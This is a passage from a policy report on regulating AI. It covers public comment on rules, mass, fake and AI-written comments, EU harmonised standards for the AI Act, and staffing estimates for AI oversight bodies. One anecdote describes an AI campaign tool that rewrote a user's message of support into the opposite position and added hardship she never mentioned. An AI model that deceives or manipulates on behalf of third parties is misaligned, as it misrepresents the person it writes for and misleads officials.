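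These figures fit the theory without proving it. Industry sent most of the comments, so most changes might favour industry even if the EPA judged every comment fairly. The students could not reliably tell large changes from small ones and often disagreed about how to classify the changes. On one measure, their agreement score was only 0.36, where 1 means perfect agreement.

The study also can't show that excess information drove the public-interest groups away, since they may have preferred to spend their money elsewhere. Courts had set deadlines for 66 of the 90 rules, probably after environmental groups sued, which suggests that these groups concentrated on getting rules issued at all. The sample may also be unusually lopsided towards business. In a study of 40 rules at four agencies, cited by Wagner and colleagues, business sent about 57 per cent of the comments.

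### Do comments make rules better?

Comments appear to change rules, since the EPA altered something on more than half of the significant issues, but the bigger decisions may be made before the comment period. Donald Elliott, a former EPA general counsel, compared the comment process to kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that really happens elsewhere. If he is right, the 84 informal contacts matter more than the 35 comments. The effect of those contacts is hard to measure because there is no earlier draft to compare with the proposal.

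Weakening a rule can also improve it, for example by removing a demand for equipment that can't work in a particular factory. An EPA official told another researcher that if the agency worked from textbooks alone it would write "ridiculous" rules, because its staff didn't fully understand what they were regulating. The air-toxics study recorded the direction of each change but not whether it was right. The EPA may also have made some proposals extra strict because it expected to weaken them later. The study therefore doesn't show whether industry's technical detail improves rules, and testimony from people involved is weaker evidence than a direct test would be.

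*Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a book published online by the Tobin Project, a research organisation, argues that past claims of capture have often been greatly exaggerated. It counts the comment period and judicial review among the defences against capture. But a comment period is a poor defence when one side seldom comments, and Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts had reviewed only 8 per cent of the same 90 rules. Companies can still gain from threatening to sue, so the low figure doesn't show that the courts had little influence.

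An AI regulator can take some precautions without deciding who is right. It can log every informal contact from the day it starts drafting, and it can ask independent researchers for comments when only companies have replied. Wagner also suggests appointing advocates for groups missing from the process. For a rule on testing AI models, the advocate might be a university laboratory paid to check the companies' claims about cost.

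### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the US government invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. It asked companies, academics, state governments and anyone else to suggest priority actions for the plan (Federal Register, 2025). People had just over five weeks to reply, until 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that ran the call with the White House, later published 10,068 responses.

The White House (2025) said the number of comments reflected Americans' deep interest in AI. It apparently didn't publish a breakdown of who had written, or say how many staff had read the comments or which ideas they had used. At 15 minutes each, reading them all once would take about 2,500 hours, or 16 person-months. The government intended to announce the plan by mid-July, so it would have needed about four people reading full time for four months, plus time for specialists to check technical claims.

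Many of the comments that organisations released themselves dealt with copyright and with whether federal law should override state AI laws, according to ML Strategies (2025), a lobbying firm. Finding one of these ideas in the final plan wouldn't prove that it came from a comment. The notice had already said that the plan would protect companies from "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", so a proposal to remove regulation could have come from officials, commenters or both. NITRD (2025) said that it would also consider the responses in updating the national strategy for AI research.

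### The EU Code of Practice

The EU took longer over its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and gave people several chances to comment. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September 2024. They included AI companies, businesses that use their models, copyright holders, campaign groups and academics. Thirteen independent experts drafted the text, with four working groups on different topics, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

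Participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. The first draft included open questions to guide their replies. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the experts received 354 written submissions on the first draft. That is about 27 for each expert, few enough for one person to read properly. The experts wrote in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the feedback had led to "substantial changes". They published a third draft on 11 March 2025 and the final Code on 10 July. By then the process had involved more than 1,400 participants and produced over 1,600 responses.

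The companies that train the models attended the general sessions and also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, the first on 23 October 2024. The experts had good reason to consult them, because the companies knew which measures were workable and would have to carry them out. But because the Code is voluntary, the companies could also refuse to sign, which gave them leverage that a campaign group didn't have.

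The Commission promised to share workshop minutes with all participants, so outsiders could learn more about these meetings than about an unrecorded phone call. Anyone can also compare successive drafts, but it is much harder to tell whether a particular change came from a company at a workshop, a written submission or the experts themselves. A table of issues and answers, like the one for the invented testing rule, would have made this clear.

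### Mass comments and fake ones

The largest US case so far concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received almost 22 million comments by the deadline. Only about 6 per cent were unique, according to ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021). Even with duplicates removed, spending one minute on each of the roughly 1.3 million remaining comments would take nearly 140 person-months.

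Many of the supposed senders had never written anything. Nearly 18 million comments were fake, according to The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*. According to Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, New York's attorney general found that the broadband industry had funded a secret campaign that produced millions of comments. There were fake comments on the other side too.

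If officials judge comments by their arguments, a million copies of a comment carry no more weight than one. Fake comments do the most damage when officials count comments as votes, or when the sender claims relevant experience. A single fake comment from someone claiming to be a nurse who uses the model every day could mislead an agency.

Campaigners worry that agencies will respond by ignoring real people. Free Press objects to treating mass public comments like fraudulent ones, and a writer at the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take the preferences the public expresses more seriously. They are right that a form letter can be sincere, and a large campaign may alert officials to a concern they had missed. But even 9,000 sincere letters can't show what the whole public thinks, because they come only from people who chose to write. An agency that needs to know how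 much risk people will accept should commission a survey.

### Comments written with AI

In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality board considered fees on gas-powered water heaters and furnaces. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for writing to officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). The board usually received no more than a handful of comments on any item. It rejected the proposal by seven votes to five.

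Agency staff contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine. Those replies are enough to show a problem but far too few to estimate how many comments were false. The agency also never established that AI had written the comments.

The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced it. Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that the consultant who ran the campaign said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but the consultant had a commercial reason to boast. One board member who opposed the fees said she did so because of the cost to households.

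A British case has better numbers but weaker evidence that AI was used. The Department of Health and Social Care received 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on tobacco and vaping, and excluded 90,835 as fraudulent. Many had come in rapid bursts from a small group of internet addresses and used the same wording, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*. All but two of the excluded responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6 per cent supported restrictions. If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be about 19 per cent, assuming that everyone answered the question.

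Researchers who studied responses to a UK consultation on tobacco and vapes described automated interference but could not establish who was behind it, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026). The repeated wording in the responses is what a simple script would produce, although headlines called the senders AI bots.

Better-written fakes would be harder to catch. Brookings' *Robotic Rulemaking* warns that tools that group similar texts will struggle if AI words every comment differently. Officials may then have to treat thousands of variations as separate arguments. AI would also make Wagner's problem worse, because a company could produce detailed objections at almost no cost. But it could help a small campaign group read and answer a 300-page submission, so the balance between rich and poor groups might shift either way.

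Identity checks don't show whether a comment reflects the sender's own views or experience. In August 2026, a writer for The Contrarian tried a campaign website that offered to help people write to California's attorney general about a media merger. She typed a message thanking him for trying to block it. The AI tool drafted a letter in her name that urged him to drop his opposition and described a period of hardship she had never mentioned. She could review the letter before sending it, but a less careful person might have sent it, and it would have passed an identity check because the sender was real.

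A 2026 U.S. House bill, H.R. 9643, would give each federal agency a year to adopt a policy on mass and computer-generated comments. A sensible policy would have staff contact a random sample of senders before the agency decides, and follow up until enough of them reply. It would also require evidence for any personal experience or test result that the agency intends to rely on. Strict identity checks for everyone would stop some fake comments but would also discourage genuine commenters, including employees with good reasons to stay anonymous.

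## Reviewing drafts of technical standards

The EU AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards written by private organisations. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements that the standard covers, so one badly worded sentence can weaken the law for every company that relies on that standard. These standards are for finished AI systems, and developers of general-purpose models have the Code of Practice instead.

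### From request to citation

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, and in 2025 it revised the request to match the final Act. The two organisations bring together the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), set up in June 2021, writes the drafts.

| Stage | What happens | What a public authority can do |
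|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission lists the legal duties that need standards | Specify what each standard must cover |
| Committee drafts | Experts appointed through national bodies write the text | Commission observers advise; national officials can join their country's committee |
| Public enquiry | National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, and anyone in a member country can send comments through them | Propose new wording |
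| Formal vote | National bodies approve or reject the final text | Try to influence their own country's vote |
| Assessment | The Commission compares the text with the law and its request | Refuse to cite the standard |
| Citation | The standard gains legal effect | A member state or the European Parliament can object; the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation |

The Commission's strongest power is refusing to cite a standard, but by then the committee may already have spent years on the text. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission must also monitor the drafting in detail. In late 2025 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that it had seven officials registered as observers on JTC 21. They explain the law and warn of problems, but they don't write the text or vote. The Commission also believes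 it has no power to interfere with technical content if a standard follows the proper procedure and complies with the law. This may restrict officials less than it seems to, since they can often present a weak test method as a failure to comply with the law.

The Commission can hire outside experts, called HAS (harmonised standards assessment) consultants, to check a finished standard. For AI, it decided to use its own staff, who apply the consultants' checklist. They check whether the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, whether someone else could reproduce the tests, and whether the requirements concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The last criterion fits a quality management standard poorly, because such a standard covers how a company runs itself.

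In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all of JTC 21's drafts for the Act. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. The Commission has since promised to assess, before the public enquiry, every standard it requested, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). After one early review, the cybersecurity drafters had to rewrite their text extensively. This took time, but faults found later cause longer delays. When the Commission relied on outside consultants, it commonly found such faults only in finished standards, which it then had to reject or send back.

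### Why a draft is harder to review than a safety case

In a safety case, the developer has to convince a sceptical reader that one system is safe. But for every product that a cited standard covers, the presumption of compliance shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An authority that thinks a product is dangerous must then show why following the standard was not enough.

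The reviewer also has less to examine. An official with doubts about Alder's safety case could ask for the test logs, but a draft standard describes tests that companies will run later, on products that may not exist yet. The reviewer has to imagine how a company with a bad product could still comply with the standard.

Length is a smaller problem. The quality management draft, prEN 18286 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), had fewer than 60 pages. But much of a standard's effect depends on its definitions, which a busy reader is likely to skip. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue page with a sample of the draft, shows that the draft defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". By that definition, a company is effective if it plans a weak test and passes it. The introduction reduces this problem by equating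 quality with compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, but a reviewer has to read the two passages together to see this.

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the existing AI management standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, would have saved a lot of work for JTC 21, the European committee drafting standards for the EU AI Act. The European Commission decided that the standard could not satisfy the Act's quality management duty, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include the chance that a company misses its own goals. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so a company could manage risk well by ISO's definition and still neglect the people its product affects.

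The Act also requires any remaining risk to be "acceptable" but gives no figure. In its checklist, the Commission warns standards writers against interpreting legal requirements. The committee therefore has to make the law precise without deciding what it means, and it could easily avoid this problem by letting each company set its own limit. Anticipating this kind of difficulty, BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) for laws with enough substance to leave standards bodies little discretion over their meaning. That would help with future laws, but reviewers of the current drafts have to work with the Act as it is.

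Drafts also depend on one another. The draft on quality management referred readers to the risk management standard for more about fundamental rights, but that standard was still a working draft. People outside the committee had to comment on the quality management draft without knowing what the final risk management standard would require.

### Two readings of one clause

Suppose Alder builds its model into a tool that ranks job applicants. Customers can let the tool search the web for information about each applicant. Alder tests it with search switched off and finds that it treats men and women alike. With search on, the tool finds applicants' social media pages and marks down women who mention having young children.

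A hypothetical draft standard contains this clause: "The provider shall test the AI system under representative conditions, as appropriate, and shall ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable." Alder could argue that it has complied with this clause, even though the clause sounds demanding.

| Words in the clause | Strict reading | Alder's reading | Change to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the AI system" | The version on sale | Any recent version | "the version that the provider will place on the market" |
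| "representative conditions" | The tools customers use | A typical laboratory setup | "in the default setting, and with every available tool switched on" |
| "as appropriate" | Alder may choose how to test | Alder may leave out a test | Delete, or require a written reason for every omission |
| "acceptable" | Within a limit that Alder can justify to others | Acceptable to Alder | "below a limit that the provider has set and justified in writing before testing" |

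The official should send the committee the replacement wording, along with the story of the biased tool. A comment that only calls the clause vague leaves the committee to find better wording, and the committee's company engineers may prefer the flexible version. The official may first have to persuade colleagues at home. A working paper from the Council of the EU asks national bodies to ensure their comments are high quality and reflect a national consensus.

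Engineers may have good reasons to resist a stricter clause. A product with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible combinations, too many for any company to test thoroughly, so the suggested change calls for tests in only two settings. Those tests could still miss a fault that appears only when a customer switches on one particular tool, so the official might also ask companies to monitor complaints after release. Precise wording can also go out of date quickly in AI. A standard could state what a company must demonstrate and put the current test methods in an annex that the committee can revise more often.

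The last change in the table only partly solves the problem. Alder would still choose its own limit, but it would have to do so before seeing the results, and an authority could challenge its reasons.

Real drafts contain similar ambiguities. According to the introduction to prEN 18286, a company can take its size into account when it applies the standard, while still providing the rigour and protection that the law requires. This could mean that a small company may keep simpler records but must run the same tests, or that it may run fewer tests. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the required rigour and protection, but a reviewer could remove the doubt by asking for an example of what a small company may simplify.

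### JTC 21's missed deadlines

JTC 21 missed the 30 April 2025 deadline in the Commission's original request by a wide margin. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, blames the complexity of the task, limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus in a very large committee. Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that the main cause was a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations can be true, since a large committee may have few members who can write a good test method.

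In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an emergency measure. If a draft passes its public enquiry, they can now publish it without a formal vote and save the comments for the next edition (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the speed-up could undermine consensus. An official at a public authority could also spot a loophole during the enquiry, propose a good correction and then see the Commission cite the uncorrected version. The Commission's own check before the enquiry therefore becomes much more important.

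The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, prEN 18286 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026), seems to have gone through a vote anyway. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and the catalogue lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Going from a complete draft to legal effect took almost a year.

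The others were further behind. The table compares the committee's plans in December 2025, as ETUC reported them, with the position in July 2026, as Luxembourg's standards authority summarised it in *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026).

| Standard | Plan in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry closes 22 January | Published |
| Risk management | Finish the draft by mid-December | In development |
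| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry from 23 January | In development, split into three parts |
| Conformity assessment (how companies prove compliance) | Enquiry by February | In development |
| Cybersecurity | Finish handling comments by the end of January | In development |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts by early 2026 | In development |

"In development" can include a draft that is already out for comment, so some of these may have been close to completion. The committee had 35 standards in development in all, some unrelated to the Act, and had published 18.

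Part of the work was handling comments, and the risk management draft received more than 400 "reconsideration requests" before it reached public enquiry. Reading and answering them at half an hour each would take 200 hours, more than a person-month, and many would need discussion by a whole working group. The committee responded by setting strict time limits for handling comments. The limits prevent endless argument, but they could also lead the committee to dismiss a difficult objection because time has run out.

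### How the delay moved the law

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and education, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the first date had held, companies would have had to comply ten weeks before the Commission cited the first standard for doing so.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. Commissioner Virkkunen said the EU was not backing down from its rules, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Council and Parliament agreed to a delay in May 2026 but chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reported. The final law, the European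 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late standards as one reason for easing the Act's burdens. It also mentions delays in setting up the national authorities and the system for checking products.

The missing standards gave everyone who wanted a delay a respectable argument for one, but it is unclear whether the EU would have postponed the rules if the standards had been ready. TRT World also mentioned lobbying by American and European technology companies and pressure from Washington.

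Fixed dates are the better design because a law that starts only when its standards are ready gives companies that dislike it a reason to slow down the committee writing them. There is no evidence that any company did this at JTC 21, but the Commission's first proposal would have increased the incentive.

### Who writes the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the committee's members and reported in January 2025 that more than half came from companies or consultancies. It later complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies were overrepresented. The Commission cited a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. According to the questionnaire's results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

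The two majorities can't both be right if they cover the same people and classify them in the same way. Some consultants may have called themselves independent, and campaigners may have been keener than company engineers to answer a questionnaire about diversity. The Commission holds no official figures. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. A headcount would also be a poor measure of influence, because people with time to write the text every week probably have more influence on it than those who attend occasionally.

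The Commission defended industry's central role by arguing that the work needs companies' technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument for letting companies take part, but it does little to justify keeping employers' names secret, since engineers could contribute the same knowledge if their affiliations were public. The Commission separately defended confidentiality by saying that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Standards bodies earn money by selling documents, and the German body charges at least €149.80 for its edition of prEN 18286 (DIN, 2026).

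Other groups do have some power. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The EU also pays consumer, trade union and environmental organisations to take part in standards work of all kinds. The consumer body ANEC, for example, receives an average of €1.37 million a year. Even so, these organisations say they struggle with the length and cost of the process.

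The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman concludes that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encourages it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Commission had assessed few finished AI standards by then, so the finding is mostly about its procedures. Knowing who proposed a clause would help reviewers decide where to look for loopholes, although they still have to judge the wording on its merits.

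### International standards and NIST's zero drafts

ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI that had published 44 standards by July 2026 and had 48 more in development. JTC 21 can adopt these texts, and it has let the international committee lead on a standard for logging what AI systems do. A company that sells worldwide can then follow one text. But European officials have less influence over a committee with members worldwide, and the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an international text may not fit European law.

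In the United States, private organisations also write most technical standards, but federal law gives AI standards no effect comparable to citation in the Official Journal. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, contributes research and staff and publishes voluntary guidance. In 2025 it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts that draw on ideas from anyone interested and that NIST offers to standards bodies as starting points. Early topics included testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets.

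A NIST zero draft lets public officials propose definitions before a standards committee has settled on its own, and lets people contribute without joining a committee. At JTC 21, Commission officials only advise on text that others write. But the standards body can rewrite whatever NIST gives it, and NIST can't deny legal effect to a bad standard. The EU could attach draft definitions of terms such as "representative conditions" to its next request for standards, while keeping its power to refuse the finished standard.

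### The cost of following a committee

Attending the meetings costs less than the rest of the work. JTC 21 held 13 plenary meetings between June 2021 and November 2025, about three a year, and the last took four days in Copenhagen. An agency that sent two people to each meeting would spend €9,000 a year on travel, assuming €1,500 per person per trip.

Staff time costs far more. JTC 21 has five working groups. Suppose an official needs a day and a half each week to follow one of them, including time to read papers and consult colleagues. Covering all five would take 18 person-months a year. A full review like the one in February 2025 would add about six more if a dozen officials each spent two weeks on it. These rough assumptions suggest that an agency needs about two full-time people to follow the whole committee properly. Those people must understand both AI testing and the law.

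Few national authorities can spare that. Luxembourg's national committee has 28 delegates from the country's market to follow the 83 standards that the European and international committees were developing in July 2026. Each delegate would have about three standards to follow on top of their ordinary job. A small authority could choose two drafts, such as the one on risk management and the one that sets the tests for the products it supervises, and split the work on the rest with authorities in other countries.

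An authority that doesn't follow the drafting will first see each standard at the public enquiry or after the vote. At the enquiry, it has a few weeks to find problems that the drafters have argued about for years, and if the committee uses the emergency procedure, the authority's comments will only affect the next edition. The Commission can still refuse to cite a bad standard, but companies would then have to work out on their own how to comply, unless the Commission issued guidance or "common specifications", its own technical rules, which the Act allows when standards fall short. In late 2025 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications, and to do so before December 2027 it would need the same experts whose scarcity delayed the standards.

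## How many reviewers an agency needs, and how it hires and pays for them

An agency can estimate how many reviewers it needs from how many person-months of reading it plans to do:

Reviewers = reports per year × (screening time + share read in depth × risk areas × rounds × person-months per area) ÷ productive months per person

### An estimate from the workload

Suppose the agency receives 40 model reports a year. About ten companies had to answer the European Commission's safety questions in August 2026. If each released two models a year and updated each report once, they would send 40 reports, counting the updates. The true number could be half or double that, and the other inputs are assumptions too.

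| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Screening time | 0.25 person-months per report | About a week to log and skim a report |
| Risk areas | 4 | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| Rounds | 1 | No second review after the company answers questions |
| Person-months per area | 4 | The outside review of DeepMind's safety case |
| Productive months per person | 10 | Two months a year go on holidays, illness and training |

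The Commission has singled out these four risk areas as serious threats, according to the Croatian article tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

With these figures, the agency needs 40 × (0.25 + 4 × 4) ÷ 10 = 65 people to read every report in depth, or 17 to read a quarter of them in depth. It needs 129 if it reads every report in depth twice, once as submitted and again after the company has answered its questions.

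The figure of four person-months per area matters most because it is the least certain input, taken from a single review of one narrow argument. The agency would need 17 people to read all 40 reports in depth if an experienced official could cover an area in one month, and 193 if it took twelve. Doubling the screening time would add only one person.

The formula also assumes that work arrives evenly through the year. A full review of one report takes 16 person-months, so finishing it within three weeks would take about 22 people. An agency with 17 reviewers couldn't meet that deadline for a single report. The estimate also leaves out incident reports, formal demands for information, standards work and the lawyers who turn a reviewer's doubts into a decision.

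### An estimate from other industries

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimated how many staff US agencies use to audit safety and compliance in several industries. They divided each estimate by the industry's revenue and multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024.

| US industry | Auditing staff | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
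| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | About 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | About 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings, telecoms devices, accounting | 30 or fewer in each | Under 30 |

They concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff if advanced AI turns out to be as dangerous as the industries near the top of the table and a few companies continue to dominate the field. They call their figures rough approximations.

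The nuclear row is especially unreliable because it multiplies 36 people by about 46, a factor that large because the industry's estimated revenue was only around half a billion dollars. Revenue is also a poor guide to how many documents a regulator has to read. If AI companies doubled their income but filed the same number of reports, this method would double the staff estimate for the same work.

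The longer version of the paper, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), includes a second estimate, which adds up the tasks in auditing one model. For a model that might pose critical risks, judging the results of model tests would take 3 to 20 people one month, and judging the company's cybersecurity would take 1 to 3 people one month. The company's governance and data would each take one person a week or two. The total is 4.5 to 24 person-months, a range that includes the 16 person-months in the workload formula.

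Running the tests takes far more people than judging them. In the same estimate, each of four demanding kinds of test, such as having weapons experts probe the model, takes 10 to 100 people one month. An agency that ran all four itself on ten models a year would need between 40 and 400 people just for that work. Whether an agency needs dozens of people or hundreds therefore depends largely on whether it only reads the company's evidence or also produces its own.

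### What the agencies have

The EU AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the unit on 28 July, and tportal reported 37 a few days later. The counts may differ only because of vacancies or who is counted as staff.

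The number of new staff on the way is less clear. On 31 July the EU was adding 38 people to the Office to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported at about the same time that the safety and compliance units had 71 people between them and expected about 40 more posts during 2027. The two reports are probably describing the same posts, in which case most of the new staff had not started work when the Office's powers began. In late September the safety unit still had only about 40 people, according to a New York Times article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

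If half of those 40 people could spend all their time on reviews, they could read about 12 of the 40 reports in depth and skim the rest. The policy organisation Pour Demain recommended a much larger team of at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI, as Christoph reports. A team of 160 could review every report in depth twice, with about 30 people left for other work. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 staff in the safety and compliance units. An opinion piece in European Business Review called for over 200, and noted that the Commission had promised a team of that size to enforce its rules for online platforms.

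The American centre, CAISI, has a regular budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's. The ratios differ because Transformer also counts half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which brings the American total to about $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

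| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140, with over 40 in the safety unit (June 2026) | €46.5 million in funding (reported in autumn 2025) |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, of whom about 90 technical (August 2025) | Roughly $80–90 million a year (2026) |
| CAISSI | Less than a third of the British number (July 2026) | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from the loan (2026) |

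The results also seem to differ. Transformer reports that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that the American centre had found. Company lists are an imperfect measure of a public body's work, though, and the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June. A bill before the House of Representatives would raise the centre's budget to $20 million, the current ceiling set by the committee that controls spending, and another draft bill would authorise $100 million.

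State offices in California, New York and Illinois could manage with much smaller teams if they did little more than the law requires. Suppose ten developers each send California a summary of internal use every quarter. Screening all 40 summaries, at a week each, would take about 10 person-months a year. Reading a random fifth of them in depth, at a month each, would add eight more, for a total of 18 person-months, or about two people. But two people can't cover biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The three states will receive similar documents from the same companies, so they could share specialists if their confidentiality rules allow it.

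EU member states must supervise most AI systems, except those that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Króliński (2026) reports in *The AI Act's enforcement gap* that by early 2026 only nine of the 27 had officially named their authorities, and ten more were in the process. Most planned to divide the work among existing regulators, with 14 bodies involved in France. Poland chose to create a single new commission, partly because its government feared that separate agencies would compete for the same few specialists.

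Poland's plan needs fewer experts but requires one body to understand everything from hospitals to banks. The government hoped to provide that breadth of knowledge by giving the competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms regulators seats on the commission. It dropped plans for an independent office for the commission's staff after the finance ministry objected to the cost. Under the February 2026 draft, the staff would work inside the digital ministry, whose policies the commission is supposed to oversee independently.

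### Why agencies struggle to hire

The AI Office has had trouble filling even the posts it has money for. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By June 2026 it had grown by only about 15 people, although some recruits may have replaced staff who left. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that in November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 more people for its wider enforcement role.

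Low pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring. The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. The EU's fixed pay scales leave managers little room to offer more. Raising the pay of 65 reviewers from $120,000 to $300,000 would cost an extra $11.7 million a year, a large sum for most of these agencies but a small one for the companies they oversee. The higher salary still wouldn't match what those companies pay, but it might attract people who want to do public work and can't afford to give up nine-tenths of their income.

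Hiring at the Commission takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's AI researchers, and the Commission faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. Many European specialists have moved to the United States or prefer to live in cities such as London and Paris, so only some of the small group who are eligible want a job in Brussels.

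Senior posts were also slow to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, was chief scientific adviser by August 2026.

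Britain has done better without matching company salaries. Its institute pays more than ordinary civil service jobs, accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical posts, and was set up to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025. The institute also started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's funding, so this comparison does not show how much each advantage contributed. Faster hiring is probably the easiest advantage to copy, because it requires neither higher salaries nor a change in who can apply.

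Security clearance can slow hiring further. Stein and colleagues recommend it for auditors who examine the inner workings of highly capable models, because the auditors' findings could help someone misuse those models. That seems justified, but few specialists can put their careers on hold while they wait for a clearance they may not get. An agency could start new staff on published frameworks and standards drafts, then give them sensitive material once they are cleared.

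Keeping reviewers matters almost as much as recruiting them. If a new reviewer needs six months to become useful and leaves after two years, the agency gets 18 months of useful work out of 24. Each reviewer then averages 7.5 productive months a year instead of ten, and reading all 40 reports in depth takes 87 people instead of 65. tportal reports that Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain wants the Commission to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay. The posts the AI Office advertised in summer 2026 were contract positions.

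### Reviewers who used to work for developers

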